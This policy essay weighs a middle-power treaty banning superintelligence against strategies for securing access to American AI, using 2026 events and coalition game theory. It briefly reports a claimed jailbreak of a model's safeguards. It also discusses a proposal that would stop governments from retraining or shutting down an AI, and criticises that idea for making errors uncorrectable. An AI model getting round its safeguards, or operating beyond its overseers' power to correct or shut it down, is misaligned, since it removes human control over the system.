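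Wagman accepts that inspectors would miss things. She wants cheating to be likely enough to come to light, and costly enough when it does, that a sensible government would not try it. Let *d* be the chance that a rival discovers a secret project in time to stop it, *G* the gain if the project succeeds, and *L* the loss if it comes to light. Cheating does not pay when

d × L > (1 − d) × G.

The loss has to be more than a quarter of the gain if the chance of discovery is 80%, and more than four times the gain if the chance is 20%. If the prize is permanent supremacy, there may be no realistic penalty large enough at 20%, so a pact would depend mostly on discovering projects early.

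Before the Washington summit in September 2026, most commentators thought even a modest pact was unlikely. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum et al., 2026) predicted little agreement. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) found that neither Trump nor Xi seemed interested in the slowdown that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) suggested that if Trump asked Xi to slow down, Xi might tell him to deal with America's runaway AI himself.

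They were right that there would be no slowdown. But the summit did produce the regular dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents, which resemble early steps in the path MIRI sketches to its treaty. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come later, and then other countries would join. By December 2026, the two governments had not announced any plan to notify each other of training runs.

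### Two declarations in the autumn of 2026

People who favour standards first can point to two declarations. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, head the list of signatories to the September call. The text that the President of the Republic of Finland published makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they release a model, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
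2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

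The third request comes closest to a treaty on superintelligence, because an institution that could verify what companies were doing might later enforce a limit. But the signatories only asked UN members to explore the idea. They did not propose thresholds or say what states should do after meeting.

The list has grown slowly from its original twenty countries, none of which were nuclear-armed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 a day later.

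The second declaration came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies, and four research and campaign groups that signed it that day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments, and omits Sakana AI of Japan, leaving nine companies. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch text adds verification.

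The table combines the first list for the September call with the Dutch list for the Paris declaration.

| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| September call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Paris declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
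| Neither | The United States, China, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Korea and many others |

At least 24 countries have therefore signed one or both of the texts. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, whose populations could bring the middle-power agreement into force, are on neither list of signatories.

Governments, researchers and companies made three commitments in Paris. They would establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. They would publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They would also share information about serious incidents and explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

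The remaining commitment, on responsibility, is the most specific about companies. Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to support independent testing where "appropriate and proportionate". They also promised to build ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage.

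The promise on training and internal use matters because a dangerous system might do harm before its developer releases it. The September call covers only tests before release. But a shutdown system cannot stop copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded. Mistral, one of the signatories, releases such models. The developers acknowledged the danger of people removing these models' safeguards, but did not promise to stop releasing the models.

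OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration but probably would not have signed a ban. Their participation gives middle powers some contact with the American firms whose work they most want to influence. Google, Meta and China did not sign, nor did the United States, although Bessent took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text "lacks teeth". It contains no shared limit on risk, and companies would follow standards that each national authority sets or recognises for itself.

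Neither declaration mentions superintelligence, so a company could comply with both and keep trying to build it. The Paris declaration also presents safety partly as a way to encourage people to adopt AI.

The American government would not sign a text that OpenAI and Microsoft accepted, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to win over the superpowers with mild rules. But it agreed to exchange incident reports with China, so it may object more to multilateral rules than to the practical measures in them. Britain still plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

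### Certifying countries

Members can put pressure on countries that ignore a standard by attaching trade rules to it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed doing this through an international AI organisation that would certify countries rather than individual companies or models.

The organisation would agree minimum standards for overseeing AI. Its inspectors would check whether a country's regulator applied them properly, for example by licensing dangerous projects and punishing companies that broke the rules. Countries that passed would receive a certificate. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. A country might have to apply these trade restrictions to keep its certificate.

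Certifying whole countries spares foreign inspectors from having to examine every laboratory. It also makes it fairly easy for an outsider to join, because it has to regulate its AI companies but not close them. Trager and colleagues drew on the example of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering that publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat business with those countries as risky, which gives their governments a strong reason to strengthen their controls.

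Certification would be hard to start without the superpowers. The United States and China together produce about two-fifths of world GDP, and as more firms use AI, fewer goods will count as made without it. If neither superpower qualified, certified countries would eventually have to refuse a large part of what both sell. They could avoid this by setting standards that both already meet, but such standards would change little. The plan would work better if one superpower joined, since the other would then risk losing its rival's market as well as everyone else's.

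### A treaty that pauses work when tests go badly

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to accept strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft, and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable.

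Governments might accept this more readily than a ban because work could continue if the audits went well. Middle powers would also have more influence than under Scher and colleagues' draft. Scholefield and colleagues list seven places with institutes or similar bodies, six of them outside the United States: Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. But a Canadian institute could pause an American project only if the American government had agreed to let it.

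There is no agreed threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their first threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Miotti, who helped write the middle-power agreement, co-wrote the strictest of these proposals. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether.

A conditional pause also depends on tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Britain's AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a model as safe. Rewording a test can change the result, and nobody can think of every way a model might cause harm. The results can also be ambiguous. A model that cannot answer questions about making a biological weapon probably cannot help a beginner make one, but answering them correctly does not prove that a model could give that help.

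The treaty would therefore have to settle who bears the burden of proof. If inspectors had to show that a model was dangerous, weak tests would let many projects proceed. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to have to show that a model is safe. Under that rule, weak tests would stop many projects, and the treaty might come close to a ban.

### The reply from people who want a ban now

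People who want an immediate ban say that standards do not stop a race, because a company that has passed its tests and reported its incidents can start work on a stronger model the next day. Scher and colleagues also doubt that anyone could write an adequate standard, because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values. On this view, a certificate could be harmful if it persuaded governments that a system was safe when no test could show that.

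Scher and colleagues raise a similar objection to waiting for warning signs. Developers cannot reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so the first clear sign might be a model that already has it. Governments would then have to control every computer able to run the model, as well as those able to train one. The researchers would rather stop early, at a level that may prove lower than necessary. Each year of delay would also spread more chips around the world and give governments more time to hide some of them.

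Defenders of standards can answer that a ban would need many of the same measures. Inspectors, shared definitions of an incident and protections for whistleblowers would all help to enforce a limit on training, and they take time to set up. Scher and colleagues also favour starting with transparency and confidence-building before strict limits. But they propose that the United States and China take those steps, and neither country has signed the September call or the Paris declaration. Shared tests in Finland and Canada would do little to verify what happens in a Chinese laboratory.

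Campaigners for a ban also object that waiting for the superpowers gives them a veto over everyone's safety. If nothing can happen until both agree, either government can block a treaty by refusing to negotiate, and a middle power can only try to persuade it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, that veto would continue after the treaty began, because its council must be unanimous.

A coalition of middle powers could overcome this veto only if it could hurt the superpowers enough to change their minds. The coalition might also damage existing cooperation. A government can sign the Paris declaration and later join a stricter treaty, but OpenAI and Microsoft might be less willing to share test results with countries that had stopped buying their products.

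## The case for securing access and bargaining power instead

Other analysts think middle powers should try to get more American AI instead of refusing to buy it. Like most supporters of a ban, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, assumes that AI will keep improving until it transforms economies and armies. In that case, Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the 193 countries without a leading AI developer have more to fear than the United States. If AI destroys jobs in California, the American government can tax the companies responsible and share out the money, while the Italian government could face the same unemployment without the tax revenue.

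Leicht expects a country that shut out foreign AI to keep growing, but much more slowly than countries that used it. Its firms would lose customers to better-equipped rivals and ask for protection, so a government that began by sheltering its AI industry might end up sheltering most of its economy. South Korea and Taiwan once protected young industries and then returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than their competitors, while ageing European countries would be trying to return as they fell further behind theirs.

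This argument against seeking independence in AI applies equally to a treaty that forbids members to use the strongest models. If the treaty stopped the superpowers, its members would have no frontier to fall behind. Until then they would face the disadvantage Leicht describes, and it would continue if the treaty failed.

### The cut-off of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a short list of American organisations access to Mythos, its most advanced model. When the company proposed to widen the list, the US government objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Around the start of June, Anthropic did extend access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). The public could use Fable, a more limited version.

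The arrangement lasted less than two weeks. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and cited a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it.

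The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards that mostly involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It said that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

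The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 1 July, nineteen days after imposing them. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the controls. The government had also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and later dropped that restriction too.

Foreign users lost access because of a dispute between the American government and an American company. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but British users lost access like everyone else. The next cut-off could last longer. The June order also cut off American customers, who had reason to complain, but if Anthropic could reliably check its users' nationality, Washington could exclude foreigners with much less disruption to Americans.

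### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world could prepare for very advanced AI, thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence first. It fears that the United States could then produce 99% of world output and leave everyone else powerless. It proposes that democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help America stay ahead of China and insist on access to frontier AI in return. The plan relies on America needing their help.

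In the first stage, middle powers would preserve as much economic and military power as they could. They would ask for the same commercial terms as American firms, and comparable access for their armed forces. To deter a cut-off in access, they could host data centres, become large customers and buy big stakes in AI companies. They would also invest in factories, robots and energy, which powerful AI needs before it can do much in the physical world. Forethought does not recommend building their own frontier models, because they would struggle to catch up.

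Middle powers would back these requests with a threat to turn to China. If Washington refused access and Beijing offered it, they should be prepared to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Forethought admits that this is far from anything governments would now consider. The threat would be especially hard for Taiwan to make, because China claims its territory. Much later, allies might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access once it had superintelligence.

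The second stage is a backup in case the United States still seems likely to dominate everyone. Middle powers would first ask for a pause. They would also demand that American superintelligence be unable to help anyone attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than its allies, but it could not use its AI to conquer them. Forethought thinks success at either stage would be enough.

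In the optimistic version, Americans give up a power they do not much want, and in return other countries trade with them and leave their data centres alone. In the pessimistic version, a binding promise would have to prevent any future American government from retraining the AI, turning it off, replacing it with a stronger one or sending soldiers to destroy its computers. The United States would have to hand military and political power to a machine permanently, which Forethought accepts might seem insane to Americans. Watching the training would not be enough for foreign inspectors to verify the promise, because they would also need to judge who would win if people tried to overrule the system.

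Forethought wants allies to start with smaller demands now, because their leverage will shrink as the American lead grows. They could ask Washington to publish the rules its AI systems follow and to make sure military AI obeys international law.

### Who would collect the gains

Forethought argues that countries could prosper without building frontier AI. Companies that invent a general-purpose technology often keep only a small share of its benefits, especially if they compete on price. The rest goes to whoever has the things that make the technology useful, such as factories, skilled workers, trusted brands and supplier relationships. Most of these are outside the United States.

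Let *a* be the share of the gains that AI companies keep, all of them American for simplicity, and *f* the fraction of the other inputs located abroad. The share going to the rest of the world is

(1 − a) × f.

If the other inputs are spread roughly like world GDP, *f* is about three-quarters. Other countries would then receive 60% of the gains if AI companies keep 20%, or about 46% excluding China, but only 15% if the companies keep 80%.

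The argument's weak point is that *f* might not stay at three-quarters. A German factory is valuable to an American AI company as long as it is hard to build another. Robots that could build factories in Ohio would reduce its value. Reed's interview with Leicht, recorded a week after the cut-off, raises the possibility that the United States would re-industrialise and cut out its foreign suppliers. The argument is therefore more convincing for the first years of rapid progress than for a world with superintelligence.

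### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend different strategies for different futures, which they sort by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems outperform free or inexpensive ones. The last column of the table applies their scenarios to a treaty that forbids members from building or using models above a ceiling.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Consequence for a state weighing such a ban |
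|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The danger is most urgent. Joining costs most for states that could have bargained for access. |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Many developers are close to the ceiling, so a ban must cover more of them. Members forgo tools that their rivals can get cheaply. |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Joining may cost a state its place among favoured customers, but there is more time to negotiate. |
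| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Joining costs little if the ceiling permits the cheap models, but governments feel little urgency. |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies have systems that nobody else can copy, and the American lead over China grows quickly. Washington has the means and the motive to keep the best models at home. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that officials have another reason to guard AI closely if they think it could win wars. Winter-Levy suggests that some middle powers could protect themselves by supplying something the Americans cannot do without.

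This scenario divides the middle powers most sharply. The Netherlands could trade its chipmaking machines for access to the best models, so it would give up a good deal by joining a ban. Kenya would give up less, because it might lose access to those models whether it joined or not.

The Carnegie researchers acknowledge that the two variables also affect each other. If foreign customers always get new models two months late and AI ability doubles every year, they are using systems about 11% less capable than the best. If ability doubles every four months, the same delay leaves them 29% behind. Leicht adds that for some uses, no fixed level of capability is enough. A bank defending itself against hackers needs AI at least as good as theirs.

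The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The June order resembles the start of Chokepoint World, and Leicht thinks rising computing costs will make it harder for cheap models to keep up. He also sees Chinese companies retreating from open release. But if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable, then Fable's advantage was small for at least that task.

Adoption matters most when the premium is small. Leicht and a co-author made this argument in writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They said middle powers have functioning economies and bureaucracies to transform and don't need to win a race that was always beyond them.

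### Sovereign AI and the Emirati bargain

Many governments say they want "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to influence, develop and use AI in their own national interest. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats some dependence on the superpowers as unavoidable and sets out four ways to manage it.

A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML, but it must then keep control of the asset. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. Many people welcomed the sale at the time, but Chatham House now counts it as a major strategic loss for Britain. Countries can also share the cost of computers and research and bargain as a bloc, as EU members do, though most of them still rely on American cloud services. A third option is to hedge by using several suppliers. Japan rents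 American computing power while paying for Japanese-language models for its government, but few countries have the expertise to manage this mix, and each superpower may distrust a customer who also buys from the other.

The remaining choice is to align with one superpower on negotiated terms. The United Arab Emirates has done this more successfully than anyone else. Under President Biden, the United States sorted countries into three tiers that determined how many advanced chips they could import. The Emirates had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, and they offered Washington a deal that the tiers did not allow. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht names this deal as the Trump administration's immediate motive for scrapping the tiers, and calls it the only serious piece of AI diplomacy by a middle power up to then.

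The Emirates also became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American project to build large AI data centres, and gained access to advanced models. Chatham House considers the country a valued partner rather than a vassal, since its investments strengthen America's position. This is a better bargain than the Vassal's Wager, because the Emirates have investments they could withhold. Still, Chatham House warns that aligned countries have few options if their patron's priorities change.

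Leicht recommends similar deals to other countries. A country would offer sites, electricity and political tolerance for data centres in return for guaranteed access, and the United States would hesitate to break the deal because it would lose computers it had already paid for. The June order shows a gap in this reasoning, because it excluded people by nationality. An American company could in principle have kept running a data centre in Abu Dhabi for American customers while refusing Emirati ones. To protect its access, the host would need the right to cut off the data centre's power and the willingness to do it.

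Few countries could copy the Emirates. Britain's industrial electricity costs three times as much as America's, and 80% of its working data centre capacity is in London, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to such deals even for countries that can afford them. She argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that European governments would be deepening Europe's dependence on American companies while giving those companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks. Her objection is strongest when the host country provides these benefits first and gets only a promise of access in return.

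### Governments that underrate AI

A government can bargain well only if it knows what access is worth, and Leicht thinks most governments don't. Biden's chip export tiers put India in the second group and split the European Union between groups, which threatened any large joint computing project. Yet senior officials in the affected governments barely protested. Visits from the heads of AI companies did not always help, because some European officials took their warnings for a sales pitch.

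Leicht worries about what such governments will do when they finally notice that they have fallen behind. They might accept Chinese infrastructure on ruinous terms. They might also try to slow AI down by restricting exports of chipmaking machines, using regulation to deprive AI companies of much of their foreign revenue, or even sabotaging data centres. He regards these as acts of desperation. Several resemble the penalties in the middle-power agreement, and its supporters would consider them prudent if many countries adopted them early and together.

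### Combining or keeping quiet

One lesson governments could draw from June is that dependence is dangerous and middle powers should combine. That month, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argued from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says they can keep a real choice between American and Chinese AI by acting as a group. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to advance this cooperation. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths.

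A government could support these partnerships and still oppose a ban, since they are meant to get members better AI or better terms. But they may be hard to build. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, argued in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. Colby has a stake in this, since the Pentagon would lose some influence if he were wrong, but Leicht is also doubtful. He told Reed that middle powers could in theory build a frontier model together, funding it as they do warplanes, without expecting a profit, but he thinks they probably won't. The United States might respond with tariffs, less intelligence sharing and a block on Nvidia chips.

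The opposite lesson is that access is valuable and middle powers should not provoke Washington. The controls did end within three weeks. Washington also has reasons to keep its customers. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, middle powers are becoming crucial buyers and suppliers of AI, and the American opportunity to shape its spread is probably shrinking. In June, 35 economies signed an American statement on AI partnership at a Pax Silica summit. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers Pax Silica the best-placed grouping of its kind, despite complaints that it is non-binding and centred on the United States.

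But the order covered every foreign national, with no exemption for citizens of loyal allies. The Commerce Department never gave its reasons, so outsiders also cannot tell whether complaints from allies helped to end the order. The episode supports having several suppliers more than it supports staying quiet. Some of those suppliers would need to be outside the United States, since Washington restricted OpenAI as well.

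The nineteen days without Fable support a ban less than its advocates might hope. The middle-power agreement would itself restrict its members' access to American models, with no date for restoring it. A government alarmed by those nineteen days would accept that only if it feared something much worse than losing access.

### Loss of control by someone else

Supporters of a ban fear a much worse outcome, in which an American company loses control of a superintelligent system. Neither a guaranteed subscription nor a share of the company would then protect anyone in London. Access does help against smaller dangers. The American firms that had Mythos first reportedly used their head start to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and foreign firms could have done the same with early access.

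Forethought's second stage could even make this danger worse. Developers can build a superintelligence that reliably refuses to attack other countries only if they know how to give it lasting aims, and people fear losing control because developers may not know how. If developers got the aims slightly wrong, they would want to retrain the system or shut it down, but Forethought's guarantee works only if the United States cannot do either. The second stage would protect middle powers from an ambitious American government with an obedient superintelligence, but it would also make any mistake in the system much harder to correct.

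The first stage has a similar problem. Middle powers that host data centres, buy shares and pay for subscriptions give the leading companies more computing power and money, which could speed up the race. Forethought concedes that alerting these governments to superintelligence could bring it sooner, and that a world with more strong states might have more wars and more reckless competition.

Defenders of the access strategy can reply that a weak country cannot slow anyone down. Forethought lists the ability to press the United States and China for a pause as a benefit of stronger middle powers. And if a ban without the superpowers would not restrain them, its members would face the same risk of humans losing control of superintelligence, while being poorer and easier to attack. The objection counts against the access strategy only to the extent that a coalition could realistically slow the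 superpowers.

In March, Chatham House (2026) judged that competition makes coordination close to impossible for now, and advised governments to prepare for an AI-driven crisis that might make it possible. A middle power could keep its access in the meantime and have a treaty ready. This plan would work after a severe cyberattack, but perhaps not after a loss of control over AI, which might leave no government able to negotiate.

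A country also cannot easily use the same leverage for both access and safety. If the Dutch government promised to keep supplying chipmaking machines in exchange for guaranteed use of American models, it could not later withhold the machines to demand a pause without risking that access. It could write a safety condition into the original deal, but Washington would probably want more in return.

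## Whether joining pays for a single state

Even if a coalition of middle powers could make a disaster with superintelligence less likely, each government would be tempted to free-ride on the others' efforts. Economists have studied this temptation since the early 1990s, mostly in pollution treaties, and their results suggest that a large coalition is unlikely to form by itself.

### Why large coalitions tend to unravel

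No authority stands above governments to make them join a treaty or keep them in one. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Let M(n) be the payoff to a member when the coalition has *n* members, and O(n) the payoff to an outsider. The two conditions are

M(n) ≥ O(n − 1), so that no member wants to leave, and

O(n) ≥ M(n + 1), so that no outsider wants to join.

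The first condition uses *n* − 1 because a country that leaves shrinks the coalition by one and still benefits from what the remaining members do. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, distinguished this kind of stability from profitability, which only requires members to do better than they would with no treaty. A treaty can easily be profitable but unstable. They found that some coalitions are both, but these usually include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

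Suppose each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs that country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. Members of a coalition also count the benefit to one another, so with *n* members each cuts *n* units.

Now let one member leave. It goes back to cutting one unit and saves (*n*² − 1)/2. Its own cut falls by *n* − 1 units, and each of the *n* − 1 remaining members cuts one unit less, since they no longer care about the leaver. The leaver therefore loses benefits worth 2(*n* − 1). Leaving pays when

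(n² − 1)/2 > 2(n − 1),

which simplifies to *n* > 3.

If ten countries shared the problem and all cooperated, each would end up with 50, compared with 9.5 if none did. But a member could save 49.5 by leaving and would lose only 18. Members would keep leaving until three were left, and the world would get about 12% of the possible gain. Only three would remain even if a hundred countries shared the problem.

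*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reached the same result in more general models. When many countries share a resource, an agreement that nobody enforces can achieve little more than the countries would by acting alone. Large coalitions can hold together if there is little to gain from them. Where there is much to gain, the treaty has to require far more of members than they would do anyway, and a country that leaves saves all of that extra effort. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) calls this the "small coalition paradox".

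Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so if one country left a treaty, the others could in principle punish it by cutting their own emissions less. That would hurt them too, so once the country had left, they would be tempted to forgive it. Barrett allowed for this in a second model, which counts only punishments the members would not rather renegotiate, and the conclusion hardly changed.

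In the pollution model, countries can adjust their effort by degrees. Pressure on a superpower may work differently, because a coalition might achieve almost nothing until it controls enough chips and markets, and a good deal after that. Such a threshold can give each state a stronger reason to join. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, Nordhaus quotes David Hume's example of two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow. Each does his share because he can see that the work would stop without him, whereas a thousand neighbours would each look for an excuse not to help. Each member of a coalition just large enough to have its effect is pivotal in the same way, because its departure would make the coalition too small to work.

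### Ten middle powers that need six

Imagine ten equal middle powers. Each faces a loss of 100 with a probability of 15%, so its expected loss is 15. If at least six of them join a treaty, the probability falls by a fifth, to 12%, which is worth 3 to each of the ten. With fewer than six members nothing changes. A member gives up 1 in lost business and access to AI. The superpowers also retaliate, at a total cost of 10, which the members share. Each member of a coalition of *n* therefore pays

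1 + 10/n.

These figures are inventions, and the reduction of a fifth is the most generous of them.

| Members | Cost to each member | Benefit to every state | Member's net gain | Outsider's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00 | 0 | −11.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0 | −3.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.43 | 3 | 0.57 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3 | 1.00 | no outsiders |

Six members stay because each gives up 2.67 for a benefit of 3, and if one left, the coalition would stop working and the leaver would get nothing. A seventh state would give up 2.43 and gain nothing, since it already has the benefit without joining. It will stay out unless the members penalise outsiders by more than 2.43.

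A coalition of six has no spare members, so an election in one country could end it. Prudent governments would like a seventh or eighth member in reserve. But a coalition of seven can lose any one member without harm, so each has a reason to leave and keep its 3.

The margin of 0.33 is also thin. If the coalition cut the danger by 17% instead of 20%, or if a government put the original danger at 13% instead of 15%, membership would no longer be worthwhile. The six would be far more committed if superintelligence threatened each state with a loss of 1,000. A working coalition would then be worth 30 to each, and no plausible burden of membership would drive a pivotal member out. The seventh state would still not join, because it would get the 30 anyway.

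The superpowers might aim all their retaliation at one member. That country would then bear a cost of 11 for a benefit of 3, and it would leave. The other five, whose costs would be only 1 each, could prevent this by each giving the target 1.67, which would bring every member's cost back to 2.67. So a coalition needs an arrangement for sharing losses before the retaliation starts, and the likely target has to believe that the others will pay.

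Economists disagree about whether payments between members strengthen a coalition. Carraro and Siniscalco found that transfers funded by members can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, provided some countries commit themselves in advance. Nordhaus thinks that bargaining over money makes coalitions less stable. Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating and split it equally, but any two can make a new deal. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and this can continue indefinitely. Compensating members only for documented losses from retaliation would leave less to bargain over than a general fund, though governments would still argue about which losses retaliation caused.

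### What a minimum participation clause can and cannot do

In the example, no state wants to sign first. A lone signatory loses 11, and even the fifth loses 3 without any benefit in return. A minimum participation clause, like the 20% thresholds in the middle-power agreement, removes this risk. With the minimum set at six, a government can sign early and bears no burden until the benefit starts.

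The clause does not specify which six of the ten governments should join, and there are 210 possible coalitions. A member gains 0.33 and an outsider gains 3, so each government would prefer that the members come from the other nine. If the governments chose separately and simultaneously, and all used the same strategy, the only equilibrium in which any might sign would have each signing with a probability of about 16%. The chance of at least six signatures would then be about one in five hundred.

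Real governments talk before they sign, which makes it more likely that enough of them join but also rewards holding out. If four of the ten convince the others that they will never join, the remaining six know that each of them is needed, and they sign. Every government therefore has a reason to be among the first to refuse, so a finance ministry that calls the treaty impossible may be bargaining.

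A high minimum number of signatures works only if the countries that have signed would really rather abandon the treaty than lower the minimum, or if the missing country controls something the coalition cannot do without. If the treaty needed all ten signatures, every state would be pivotal, and each would give up 2 for a benefit of 3. But if one refused, the other nine could still gain 0.89 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause. The tenth state can foresee this, so it refuses. The Netherlands might be indispensable because of its chipmaking machines, but most countries are not.

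The clause may also stop protecting members once the treaty is in force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. If one of six members left, the other five could still be bound, each giving up 3 for no benefit. To prevent this, the treaty would need a second clause suspending its obligations when membership fell too low.

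### Making it expensive to stay out

Nordhaus's solution is to turn the treaty into a club, with dues for members and a penalty for non-members. In his climate club, members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested this in a model of 15 world regions, with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0% to 10%. For each combination, a computer searched for a coalition that no group of regions would want to change.

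With no tariff, no region joined. In another run, the club began with the rich countries that had accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol, and without penalties it always dissolved. Small tariffs worked for modest targets. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or 3% brought in every region. At $50 a tonne, a tariff of 5% achieved more than 90% of the possible gains.

At $25 a tonne, with other rich countries already in the club and no tariff on outsiders, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining. About 70% of that swing comes from the money it would make by imposing tariffs on the remaining outsiders, and the rest from avoiding tariffs on its own exports.

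At a carbon price of $100 a tonne, the club mostly failed. Even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in, because many regions preferred paying it to joining. At mid-range tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than a $50 target. The designers of an AI treaty face a similar choice. A low ceiling on training, combined with a ban on using foreign models, would restrain each member more but might attract so few members that it restrained AI development less worldwide.

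Among the ten middle powers, a penalty just above 2.43 for staying out would bring in the seventh state. Each later state would face less retaliation, because more members would share it, so the same penalty would also bring in the eighth, ninth and tenth. If the threat worked, nobody would have to carry it out. But it might not be believable, because the six members each have a surplus of only 0.33, and if penalising the other four used up more than that, the treaty would no longer benefit them.

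The analogy with climate is weakest on whether joining pays for a single state. In Nordhaus's model, a country that imposes a small tariff comes out ahead because foreign exporters absorb part of the cost and the country keeps the revenue. The middle-power agreement's limits on trade in AI hardware and services would hurt both members and non-members. A plain tariff on goods from non-members would cost the coalition less, but it would also do less to slow an AI laboratory.

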